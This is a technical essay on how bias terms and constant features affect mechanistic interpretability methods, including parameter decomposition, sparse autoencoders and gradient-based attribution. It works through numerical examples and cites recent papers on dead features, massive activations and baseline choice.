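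In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the theoretical companion to *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use an uncentered matrix that includes the constant. Their method first rescales the activations so that every remaining direction has a mean square of one. They show that, apart from special cases such as ties, an invertible linear change of the activations doesn't affect the final coordinates. Replacing the constant 1 with 10 is such a change, so the constant's size doesn't matter here. But a resulting feature can still combine the constant with an input.

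The paper also points out that a linear dependence among a layer's activations leaves some of the next layer's weights undetermined. With the extra coordinate, this applies to any activation that never varies. If an activation equals 5 on every input in the dataset, raising a neuron's weight on it by 0.2 and lowering the neuron's bias by 1 changes nothing on those inputs. The network's behavior on the dataset therefore doesn't determine how the constant is split between the weight and the bias, just as regression data can't separate an intercept from the effect of a predictor that never changes.

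### Biases in parameter decomposition

Folding would seem especially useful for *parameter decomposition*, which breaks a network's parameters, instead of its activations, into a sum of components. Each component should implement one simple mechanism, and the network should need only a few of them on any given input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an early version, called attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and tested it on toy models. They do not decompose biases. They note that the biases could be an extra column of each weight matrix, which corresponds to using a homogeneous coordinate, but for simplicity they treat them as a separate component that is active on every input. This component is, in effect, the parameter version of a constant feature.

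Folding would have forced them to choose a size for the constant, because their method penalizes the singular values of each component, raised to a power p between 0 and 1. Consider a layer with one input and two neurons. One neuron has a weight of 3 and no bias, and the other has a weight of 0 and a bias of 4. If the constant is 1, the augmented matrix has singular values 4 and 3, and with p = 0.5 the penalty is 3.73. If the constant is 10, the singular values are 0.4 and 3, and the penalty is 2.36. A larger constant would reduce the penalty for putting biases into components, which could change the components that the method finds.

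In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) break each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction v and write one direction u. They train a second network to predict how much of each piece can be removed on a given input without changing the output, then test the predictions by removing random amounts of each piece. They treat biases as the earlier paper did and again leave decomposing them to future work.

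With folded biases, each of these pieces would read v·x plus its own offset. The offsets would have to add up to the layer's bias, but that doesn't determine them. If two pieces write to the example neuron, its bias of −4 could belong entirely to one of them, or each could have −2. The split would have to depend on the method's other criteria, such as how often each piece is needed.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a further version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It broke 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. This version also searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove, because random removal can miss serious errors.

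The method also penalizes pieces that the model needs often, and the penalty per use grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. In a batch of 65,536 token positions, the penalty per use is about 16 units for a piece needed at every position and 9.4 for one needed at 1% of positions. The method can still keep a piece that supplies a constant, but that piece receives the highest penalty per use.

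Such pieces can arise even if a method sets the bias terms aside, because ordinary weights also supply constants. In the example neuron, the weight on x1 contributes 5 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Removing it lowers the average pre-activation from 1 to −4 and turns the neuron off on most inputs. A decomposition would therefore mark this weight as necessary on many inputs, mainly because of its constant contribution and much less because that contribution varies with x1.

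Removing a weight implicitly uses zero as a baseline in activation space, although the 2026 paper counts not having to choose a baseline as an advantage of working on parameters. Removing the weight on x1 affects this neuron exactly as setting x1 to zero would, and zero is ten standard deviations below the mean of x1. Removing half the weight is equivalent to halving x1, which on a typical input puts it about five standard deviations below the mean.

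## Biases and constant features in sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder can store a constant in its decoder bias or in a dictionary element that is active on every token. Only the dictionary element counts against sparsity, but training often ends up with something closer to that option.

### Two conventions for the decoder bias

An SAE turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then turns f into a reconstruction x̂. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

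f = act(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = D·f + b_dec

Here W_enc is the encoder matrix, b_enc holds one offset per feature, the columns of D are the dictionary directions (usually of length one), and b_dec is the decoder bias. The function act makes f sparse and nonnegative. In a *TopK* SAE, act keeps the k largest positive entries and sets the rest to zero. Other SAEs use ReLU and add an *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the sum of the entries of f.

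Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use a version that does not subtract the decoder bias from the input:

f = act(W_enc·x + b_enc)

The two versions can compute exactly the same functions, because

W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc·x + (b_enc − W_enc·b_dec)

Suppose a feature weights the example neuron's two inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, and b_dec is (10, 0). On the input (11, 2), an encoder that subtracts b_dec first gives 0.6·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.2 with an offset of zero. An encoder that doesn't subtract b_dec gets 0.6·11 + 0.8·2 = 8.2 from the weights and needs an offset of −6 to reach 2.2. This offset may look like a high threshold when it only cancels the mean.

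The conventions differ more during training. If the SAE subtracts b_dec from its input, starting b_dec at the activation mean centers both the input and the output. Otherwise, the encoder still receives raw activations. According to Simon and colleagues, Anthropic researchers started the bias at the mean in 2023 but omitted this step in later work, while OpenAI researchers centered their activations and said only that it "helps training".

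### The best decoder bias is usually not the mean

Hold the feature activations fixed and choose the decoder bias c that minimizes the average of ‖x − D·f − c‖². The best choice is the average of what the features leave over:

b_dec = E[x] − D·E[f] = μ − Σⱼ E[fⱼ]·dⱼ

This is the regression formula b = ȳ − w·x̄ with features in place of predictors. If an SAE subtracts b_dec from its input, changing b_dec also changes f, but adjusting b_enc can undo that, so the formula still holds at the optimum.

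Feature activations are never negative, so their average contributions usually don't cancel. Suppose a feature has the value 5 on 20% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and nothing else varies along its direction d. It adds 0.2·5 = 1 to the mean. After mean-centering, tokens with the feature are at 4 and tokens without it are at −1. If the feature stands for French text, every English token seems to contain a little of the opposite of French. The formula gives a decoder bias of 1 − 1 = 0 along d, which returns tokens without the feature to zero.

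If the decoder bias stayed at the mean, the feature could reach 4 on the French tokens but could not go down to −1 on the others. The average squared error would be 0.8, a fifth of the variance along d. A second feature pointing along −d could remove this error by taking the value 1 on the other 80% of tokens. It would look like a common, meaningful feature but would only correct the bias.

In factor analysis, no data can separate the intercepts from the average factor levels. An SAE has this problem only with features that are active on every token. If a feature with decoder direction d ranges from 3 to 5, the SAE can lower it by 2 on every token and add 2d to the decoder bias without changing any reconstruction. It can't do this with a feature for French text, which is already at zero on most tokens and can't go lower.

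### What a constant feature costs

An L1 penalty with coefficient λ adds 5λ to the loss on every token for a feature that always equals 5. The decoder bias has no penalty, like an unpenalized intercept in ridge regression, so the L1 penalty favors moving as much of a feature's constant part as possible into the decoder bias.

TopK limits the number of active features to k but does not penalize the size of their activations. With k = 64, a constant feature uses one of the 64 places on every token, and moving it to the decoder bias frees that place for a feature that varies. But if a feature has to be active anyway, TopK does not favor an activation range of 1 to 3 over a range of 3 to 5, or the reverse.

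When an SAE allows k active features per token, each of those k slots matters less if k is large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that when k reaches about 256, and especially at 512, SAEs trained on GPT-2 small begin to learn many features that are active on a large share of tokens. GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions, so with that many active features an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance, much as principal component analysis does.

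Under either rule, the decoder bias is the most efficient place to store a constant. This holds for the best possible SAE, which gradient descent may not find.

### How a large mean leaves features dead

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. On GPT-2, almost every feature was in use. On AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, over 70% of the features were *dead*, meaning they never activated on any input.

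They traced most of the difference to the activation mean. If the biases start at zero, a feature with encoder weights w has the pre-activation

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is a constant shift, and the second varies with the input. If the shift is very negative, no input can switch the feature on. The severity of the problem depends on the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For the example neuron's inputs, γ is 10/√5, or about 4.5.

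The encoder weights start as random directions. In d dimensions, the shifts of different features have a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√d, while a single feature's varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Over N tokens, the varying part can be expected to reach about C of its standard deviations, where C is 4.26 for N = 100,000. A feature is dead if its shift is further below zero than that, which happens to a fraction

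Φ(−C/γ)

of features. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The number of dimensions cancels out.

TopK sets a higher bar, because a feature must also rank among the k largest on at least one token. When the mean is large, nearly the same k features win every time. The fraction that never wins is then about Φ(t − C/γ), where t is 2.42 if 64 of 8,192 features can be active. The two formulas give these values:

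| γ | Never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

The second formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3, so the 3% is a rough figure. As γ grows, the first column approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The second column approaches 99.2%, which is all but the same 64 features.

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of dead features at initialization in 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features that were never positive and 0.89 for features that never made the top k. They rescaled each token's activation vector before computing γ, since the vector's length doesn't affect which features activate. The first formula predicted too many dead features in layers where extreme values are common. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the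 varying part typically reached 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate some features predicted to be dead.

Centering tests the explanation more directly. It reduced the share of dead features at initialization from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. The main exception was Evo1, a DNA model, where 73% remained dead. Four of its 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, so features that don't align with those four are rarely selected.

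The problem was much milder for language. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they compared, even without centering, though these models were fairly small, such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Their results make a strong case for centering protein and image activations, but don't show that an SAE trained on uncentered language model activations must lose features.

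### Why training is slow to fix the bias

The decoder bias could learn the mean during training and revive the dead features. A feature whose pre-activation is always negative gets no gradient, so its weights don't change, and it can become active only if the bias changes. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias in an experiment with artificial data, these features stayed dead permanently.

After two million training steps, the bias had learned about 90% of the mean with γ at 20, but only 50% to 70% with γ at 30 or more. In AlphaFold3 and two other real models, it had learned less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps.

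One reason is that an encoder weight multiplies the input, so when the mean is large, a small change in the weight has a large effect, while the bias has to move the whole distance to the mean. The other reason is that the features and the bias are trained to reduce the same error, so once the active features reproduce the mean, little error remains to push the bias toward it. In another test with artificial data, the bias learned 99% of the mean within about 120,000 steps when the researchers froze all the weights, but only 87% after a million steps when the features could learn too. The constant therefore ends up in the features, even though the bias could represent it more efficiently.

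Starting the bias at the center of the activations avoids the delay. It also improved the features that survived. On ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 features captured 73. Training can still move the bias away from its starting value, toward μ − D·E[f].

Simon and colleagues use the geometric median as the center, which minimizes the sum of the distances to the activations. The mean minimizes the sum of the squared distances, so a few huge activations affect it much more. The choice made little difference in 15 of 19 models, but it mattered a lot in the others. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of features were dead at initialization without centering, 89% were dead after subtracting the mean, and none were dead after subtracting the geometric median. A few tokens with extreme activations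 had pulled the mean far from the typical token.

### A direction that centering does not remove

Such tokens cause another problem that no single bias vector can solve. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. They subtracted the mean first, but massive activations still caused PC1, the direction of greatest variance, to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

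Suppose a coordinate equals 2,500 at 1% of tokens and zero at the others. Its mean is 25. Centering changes the two values to 2,475 and −25 but leaves the variance at 61,875. If all the other directions together have a variance of 1,000, this coordinate accounts for 98% of the total. It has the same value at every token where it is nonzero, but the difference between those tokens and the rest is the largest source of variation in the data. The ratio γ is only about 0.1 here, so a low γ does not rule out such a coordinate.

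The first principal component can point in nearly the same direction as the mean, even after researchers subtract the mean. In Pythia-1.4B, the two have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Subtracting the mean removes the average amount along this direction but not the differences between tokens.

In some models, the constant is tied to the first position. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text and recomputed the principal components, PC1's share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. It hardly changed in Pythia-1.4B (still 92%) or Qwen-2.5-7B (99.7%), so leaving out the first token isn't a general solution.

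### Many ways to build the same direction

Delisle and Tan trained each SAE with several random seeds and checked which features recurred. They counted a feature as recurring if the other dictionary had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They also ranked features by importance, meaning the increase in the language model's loss when they set a feature to zero in the reconstruction.

In GPT-2, important features were unexpectedly less likely than others to recur in another run. On average, 47 of the top 50 failed to recur, while about 27 would be expected to fail among 50 features chosen at random.

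The reason is that an SAE can build PC1 in many equivalent ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it. To produce 100v, an SAE can use one feature that points along v, or it can use two features with the directions

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

If both have the value 100, their sum is 100v, because the parts along u cancel. Another run can use a different perpendicular direction, and its features will then have a cosine of only 0.25 with the first pair. Under TopK, these solutions are equally good as long as enough features can be active.

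Removing d₁ alone removes half of the PC1 component and leaves an uncancelled −87 along u. The second effect causes most of the increase in loss. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to PC1 reproduced 97.5% of the increase. A high importance score for such a feature mainly reflects a broken cancellation, so it is poor evidence that the language model uses the feature's direction.

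Delisle and Tan call these features *tiles*. Each SAE had 38 to 106 of them, only about 1% of its active features, but they filled the top of the importance ranking in the worst affected models. In the two Gemma-2 models with the smallest PC1 shares (78% and 70%), about 90% of the top 50 features recurred.

An L1 penalty should help, since the pair above has a total size of 200 and a single feature along v would have a size of only 100. Adding such a penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of recurring features in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. However, the penalty did not reduce the tiles to one clean feature. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, though most of them now recurred from run to run.

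The researchers also tried giving PC1 its own feature by initializing one dictionary direction along it. This cut the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to 68%. But the SAE then left 16.5% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, up from 14.9%.

### Correcting the variance explained

A dominant direction also distorts the most common measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance that it explains. Let w1 be PC1's share of the variance. Write U for the unexplained fraction of the total variance, U_PC1 for the unexplained fraction along PC1, and U_rest for the unexplained fraction in all other directions. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so

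U = w1·U_PC1 + (1 − w1)·U_rest

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. That leaves

U_rest/U ≈ 1/(1 − w1)

If PC1 has 90% of the variance, the true error in the other directions is ten times what the overall figure suggests. On held-out text, Delisle and Tan measured:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
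| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.037% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE performs worse than the Gemma SAE outside PC1, even though it explains more of the overall variance (99.96% compared with 93.3%). The overall figure has the same weakness as an R² measured from zero.

Many published dictionaries are less affected. Delisle and Tan found that the ratio of error outside PC1 to overall error was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, but about 2 in Gemma Scope 2. The GPT-2 SAEs avoid the problem by normalizing each token. In the original, unnormalized activations, one of them has a ratio of 10.9. For Qwen Scope, whose developers left extreme activations out of training, the typical ratio was 98.8 on all tokens. At the early and middle layers tested,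 it fell to about 1.03 after the researchers excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations. Researchers who report variance explained therefore need to describe the tokens and normalization they used.

### Bypassing PC1

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to keep PC1 out of the dictionary. For each token, they compute the amount of PC1,

p = v·(x − μ)

and train the SAE to reconstruct x − μ − p·v. They then add μ + p·v back before the activation returns to the language model, which needs this component for its attention sinks. In effect, the SAE's free constant gains a second part whose size can differ from token to token.

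With this *bypass*, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Reconstruction error outside PC1 fell in every model, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by at most 4.9% in the others. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions did 44% less damage to its predictions.

Most of the improvement probably comes from the feature slots that the bypass frees. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had been partly aligned with PC1. At ordinary tokens, about 27 features were partly aligned with it in Qwen, compared with 3 in GPT-2, which may explain why Qwen improved so much more. The comparison slightly favors the bypass, because it uses 64 features plus the number p. With 63 features plus p, the bypass kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other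 models.

For an existing SAE, a simpler option is to exclude features partly aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking. This leaves the dictionary unchanged, but 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 features recurred. In an experiment on Pythia-1.4B, researchers edited five of the top 50 features to change the model's choice between "is" and "are". The edits never worked with the original ranking, but they worked 32% of the time after the aligned features were excluded and 37.5% of the time with the bypass.

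The bypass doesn't make SAEs reliable in general. Only 44% to 68% of features across the whole dictionary recurred, whether or not the SAE had the bypass. Simple classifiers built on SAE features were about as accurate with the bypass as without it, and written explanations of the most important features were less accurate with it for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Dense features are not all constant

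Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied what they call *dense* features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. A constant feature is the extreme case, active on 100% of tokens, but most dense features vary a good deal.

Many frequently active features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can rise above or fall below the level set by the decoder bias. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. In Gemma 2 2B, one pair in each SAE reconstructed most of PC1.

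To find out whether dense features are a product of SAE training, the researchers removed the directions they span from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE. It learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of the same number of other features did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that dense features reflect something in the language model. The experiment is good evidence that the features depend on particular directions in the model's activations, but it doesn't show why they are dense. A badly placed decoder bias can also produce a pair of opposing features, as in the example of French text, and removing their direction would eliminate that pair too.

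Features whose role the researchers could identify provide stronger evidence. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, so they carry the position averages that a single decoder bias can't represent. Near the end of the model, 21 dense features raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a particular letter. One pair in the same layer tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction made the model more certain, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalization factor fixed. The direction apparently changes the length of the vector, and therefore how strongly normalization shrinks everything else.

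These cases are a reason to avoid penalizing dense features until they disappear, which some researchers have tried. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. They suggest designing SAEs with separate capacity for dense directions. The PC1 bypass does this for a single direction.

### A separate bias for each token

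Other constants depend on the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many features in an existing set of SAEs mostly reflect such simple properties of the input. They suggest that this happens because training data repeat individual tokens and short phrases far more often than any particular wider context. Their solution is to add a table T with one vector for every token in the vocabulary:

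x̂ = D·f + b_dec + T[token]

The earlier derivation applies to each token separately, so the best entry for a token is the average of x − D·f − b_dec over all its occurrences. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the table contains about 39 million numbers, but using it takes only a lookup and none of the k active features. According to the online post *Tokenized SAEs*, SAEs with the table generally reached the same loss about eight times faster than SAEs without it across the layers of GPT-2 small.

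In a discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, one reader proposed subtracting the token's vector in the table from the encoder's input, as many SAEs do with the shared decoder bias. The developers replied that they hadn't considered this, because the encoder might use the full information. Subtracting the token's vector changes which functions the SAE can represent, because one encoder offset per feature can't compensate for 50,257 different vectors. The shared bias doesn't have this effect, since b_enc can compensate for it.

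A table of this kind should absorb some massive activations but not others. Llama-3.1-8B normally starts every text with the same special marker, so the table can store the massive activation in that marker's entry. In GPT-2, any word can come first. If a word comes first in one of every hundred occurrences, its entry averages one huge value with 99 ordinary ones and is wrong in both cases. Representing the massive activation in GPT-2 requires a bias that depends on the position as well as the word.

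## How attribution methods assign the bias's share

An attribution often has no separate place for a constant, unlike a sparse dictionary, which can store one in its decoder bias. A heatmap of an image, for example, has one number for each pixel and none for the network's biases. The method's designer has to leave out the biases' contribution, divide it among the inputs, or absorb it into a reference value.

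### Gradients, paths and completeness

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear function without a bias term, these products are simply the terms of the sum, weight times input.

*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, follows a straight line from a baseline x⁰ to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the distance that each input moves:

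aᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of completeness. The first requires the contributions to add up to the output f(x), and the second requires them to add up to the difference f(x) − f(x⁰), where x⁰ is the baseline. Integrated gradients always meets the second version, because integrating the gradient along a path from x⁰ to x gives the total change in the output. The first version is stronger, according to *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020), because a method that meets it for every input can also meet the second by subtracting the baseline's contributions from the input's.

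Completeness alone doesn't determine an attribution, because it is only one equation, and an image classifier may have 150,000 inputs, with one contribution to find for each. In the example neuron, contributions of 3.5 and 0 would add up to the output on (11, 2), but so would 100 and −96.5. Researchers therefore add other requirements, such as a contribution of zero for any input the model ignores.

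### Four divisions of the same output

The two methods produce four different attributions for the neuron ReLU(0.5·x1 + x2 − 4) on the input (11, 2), depending on the baseline and the treatment of the bias.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Bias | Starting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5.5 | 2 | −4, left over | none |
| Integrated gradients from zero, bias fixed | 2.57 | 0.93 | none | 0 |
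| Integrated gradients from zero, bias folded in | 5.5 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the mean | 0.5 | 2 | none | 1 |

Every row adds up to 3.5, but the first row does so only if you include the −4, which gradient times input doesn't report.

In the second row, the pre-activation at a fraction α of the path is 7.5α − 4. The neuron stays off until α reaches 0.533, so the gradient is zero up to that point and (0.5, 1) afterward. This multiplies both contributions by 0.467. In effect, the method divides the −4 between the two inputs in proportion to their contributions, assigning −2.93 to x1 and −1.07 to x2.

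If the bias were +4 instead, the neuron would be on along the whole path, so the inputs would receive their full 5.5 and 2, and the 4 would be the neuron's output at the baseline. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients therefore lowers this neuron's input attributions when the bias is negative but doesn't raise them when it is positive.

The third row uses a homogeneous coordinate that also starts at zero. The pre-activation is then 3.5α, which is positive for every α above zero, so the gradient never changes and the bias gets its own entry.

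The last row starts at the average input, where the neuron outputs 1. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, use this reference point in explanations for people without technical training. They approximate an AI's predictions, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, with a linear formula. Subtracting the average from each attribute makes the formula's bias the prediction for the average patient, rather than for a patient with a body mass index of zero.

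The mean baseline also has an advantage when the neuron is off. At (9, −2), the pre-activation is −1.5 and the output is 0. The first three methods assign zero to every input. With the mean as the baseline, the output falls from 1 to 0 over the first 40% of the path, and integrated gradients assigns −0.2 to x1 and −0.8 to x2, so only this version identifies x2 as the main reason the neuron switched off.

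### Why folding makes integration unnecessary

The first and third rows agree because ReLU scales proportionally. For any positive k,

ReLU(k·z) = k·ReLU(z)

With the bias folded in as an input, doubling (1, 11, 2) doubles the output from 3.5 to 7. With a fixed bias, doubling (11, 2) gives 15 − 4 = 11. When a function's output scales in proportion to its input, its gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input. Averaging the gradient along that line therefore gives the same result as using the gradient at the input, and gradient times input already sums exactly to the output.

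The same holds for a deep network if every layer's bias shrinks along with the input. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, derive this by treating each ReLU as a mask that keeps some units and deletes the others. For a given input the mask is fixed, so the whole network reduces to a linear function of the input and the biases:

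f(x) = x · ∂f/∂x + Σ b_l · ∂f/∂b_l

The sum runs over the layers l. Suppose a second layer doubles the example neuron's output and subtracts 1, which gives 2·3.5 − 1 = 6. The formula assigns 11 to x1, 4 to x2, −8 to the first bias and −1 to the second.

The decomposition can also start from a hidden layer. Grabska-Barwińska writes one out for each layer, adding the contributions of that layer's activations to those of all later biases. In the two-layer example, the hidden neuron contributes 7 and the second bias −1. The biases' total is −9 when counted from the input and −1 when counted from the hidden layer, so anyone reporting "the biases' share" has to name the layer.

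Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, also scales proportionally. The GELU function in GPT-2 doesn't, because it turns 1 into 0.84 but 2 into 1.95, which is more than double. So in a network with GELU, folding the biases in doesn't make gradient times input exact.

### What a constant shift changes

The two digit classifiers that Kindermans and colleagues compared differ only in their pixel scale and in their first-layer biases, which compensate for the difference in scale. The equivalent change for the example neuron is to measure x1 from 10 instead of 0, which changes the bias to 1. On the same input as before, gradient times input then assigns 0.5 to x1, 2 to x2 and 1 to the bias.

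Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should satisfy *input invariance*. If a transformation of the input makes no difference to the model, it should make no difference to the heatmap. Their results for a uniform shift of all pixels were:

- Raw gradients did not change, because the two networks have the same weights.
- Gradient times input changed, since it multiplies by the shifted pixels.
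- Integrated gradients changed with a baseline of zero but not with a black image, which they defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backward from layer to layer in proportion to each input's contribution, changed because it implicitly measures from zero.

Whether this is a defect depends on what zero represents. An image of zeros is black in the first network's pixel scale and white in the second's, so integrated gradients compared the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. We would therefore expect the two heatmaps to differ.

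Moving the baseline together with the data removes the disagreement for any shift m, because (x + m) − (x⁰ + m) = x − x⁰ and the gradients along the two paths are equal. The black image worked as a baseline under a uniform shift because it was set to the lowest pixel value, which shifts with the data. It stopped working when the researchers added a checkered pattern to every image. The correct baseline was then the black image plus the pattern, but using the lowest pixel value still produced a uniform image.

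In one demonstration, they chose a digit and solved for the shift that would make gradient times input produce a drawing of a cat over it, limiting the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline then also produced a cat. In the original pixel scale, though, the shifted network's zero baseline is the image −m, a negative of the added pattern, so a comparison between a digit and that baseline should include the cat.

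For integrated gradients, then, the attributions change because the shift moves the reference point, not because the calculation is wrong. In practice, though, gradient times input has no baseline setting, so its users may not realize that they are measuring from zero, or that routinely rescaling the pixels has changed what zero means. A person might notice a cat in a heatmap, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion would be hard to spot in a model of sound or language.

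PatternAttribution passed every test. It derives its reference point from the covariance between inputs and output, which doesn't change when a constant is added. For the example neuron without its ReLU, and with uncorrelated inputs, it divides the pre-activation among the inputs in proportion to how much each contributes to its variance. x1 gets 6% and x2 gets 94%, or 0.21 and 3.29 on the input (11, 2).

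These shares don't depend on the input. On (15, 0) the neuron also outputs 3.5, and x2 again gets 3.29, even though x2 is at its mean and x1 is five standard deviations above its mean. In a deep network the shares depend somewhat on the input, because the input affects which units are active, but the single neuron shows that an attribution can be invariant to shifts and still misleading.

### Crediting the biases or spreading them

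In 2019, Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proposed reporting the biases' contributions alongside the inputs'. Their method, FullGrad, uses the formula that Ruiz and colleagues later derived in another way. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, each bias has a contribution at every position, so FullGrad can display these contributions as images too.

The list of contributions is complete, but it still depends on the choice of zero. Shifting the zero of x1 by 10 lowers its contribution from 5.5 to 0.5 and raises the bias's contribution from −4 to 1. The list shows both changes, so a reader can check that they cancel.

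FullGrad's final heatmap loses this advantage. According to Grabska-Barwińska, the method takes the absolute value of each contribution, rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the maps to the size of the image and adds them up. The result no longer sums to the output, and contributions of opposite sign no longer cancel. For instance, two layers can pass on a value x by computing ReLU(x + 100) − 100. Their biases contribute 100 and −100, which sum to zero, but the absolute values sum to 200.

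The alternative is to divide the biases' contributions among the inputs, as the 2019 paper *Bias Also Matters* proposed. This needs a rule for the division, and even simple rules disagree about the example neuron:

| Rule for dividing the −4 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.5 | 0 |
| In proportion to contributions (5.5 and 2) | 2.57 | 0.93 |
| In proportion to weights (0.5 and 1) | 4.17 | −0.67 |

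All three rules are complete, but x2's contribution is positive under one, zero under another and negative under the third. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline and layer-wise relevance propagation, in the form that Kindermans and colleagues tested, both give the same result as the second rule. This agreement doesn't make the rule correct, since all three calculations use the same zero baseline.

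### Training without biases

A network without bias terms has no bias contribution to assign. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes image classifiers designed this way. A B-cos unit multiplies its usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine between its weights and its input, so it responds strongly only when the two point in similar directions. The normalization layers have no offsets either. For any image, the output of a convolutional B-cos network is then exactly a matrix times the input, so the pixels' contributions add up to the class score.

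These networks were nearly as accurate as standard ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the usual training schedule, the B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy, 0.2 percentage points below the standard network, and the largest gap among the convolutional networks was 2.0 points. With a longer schedule designed for ConvNeXt, a newer architecture, the gap was as large as 5.0 points.

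The accuracy gained from biases seems to vary by architecture, although Böhle and colleagues call it minor. When they trained the standard architectures without biases, accuracy was lower than in the published versions with biases by 0.8 points for VGG-11, 2.6 for ResNet-50 and 7.3 for ResNet-101. Some of this gap may come from differences between training runs.

Grabska-Barwińska lost less performance by starting from a network already trained with biases. She gradually shrank the biases of ResNet-50 to zero while training the network to keep its original outputs. The final version kept more than 99% of the original's performance. VGG-16, an older classifier, recovered its full performance.

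Removing the bias parameters doesn't prevent a network from building a constant. Some B-cos networks used the image edges, which are present in every picture, to add a large positive amount to every class's score, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The explanations were accurate, but they highlighted the top edge of the image instead of the object. Subtracting the average score of all classes removed the effect, as did training targets that no longer rewarded very negative scores for the wrong classes.

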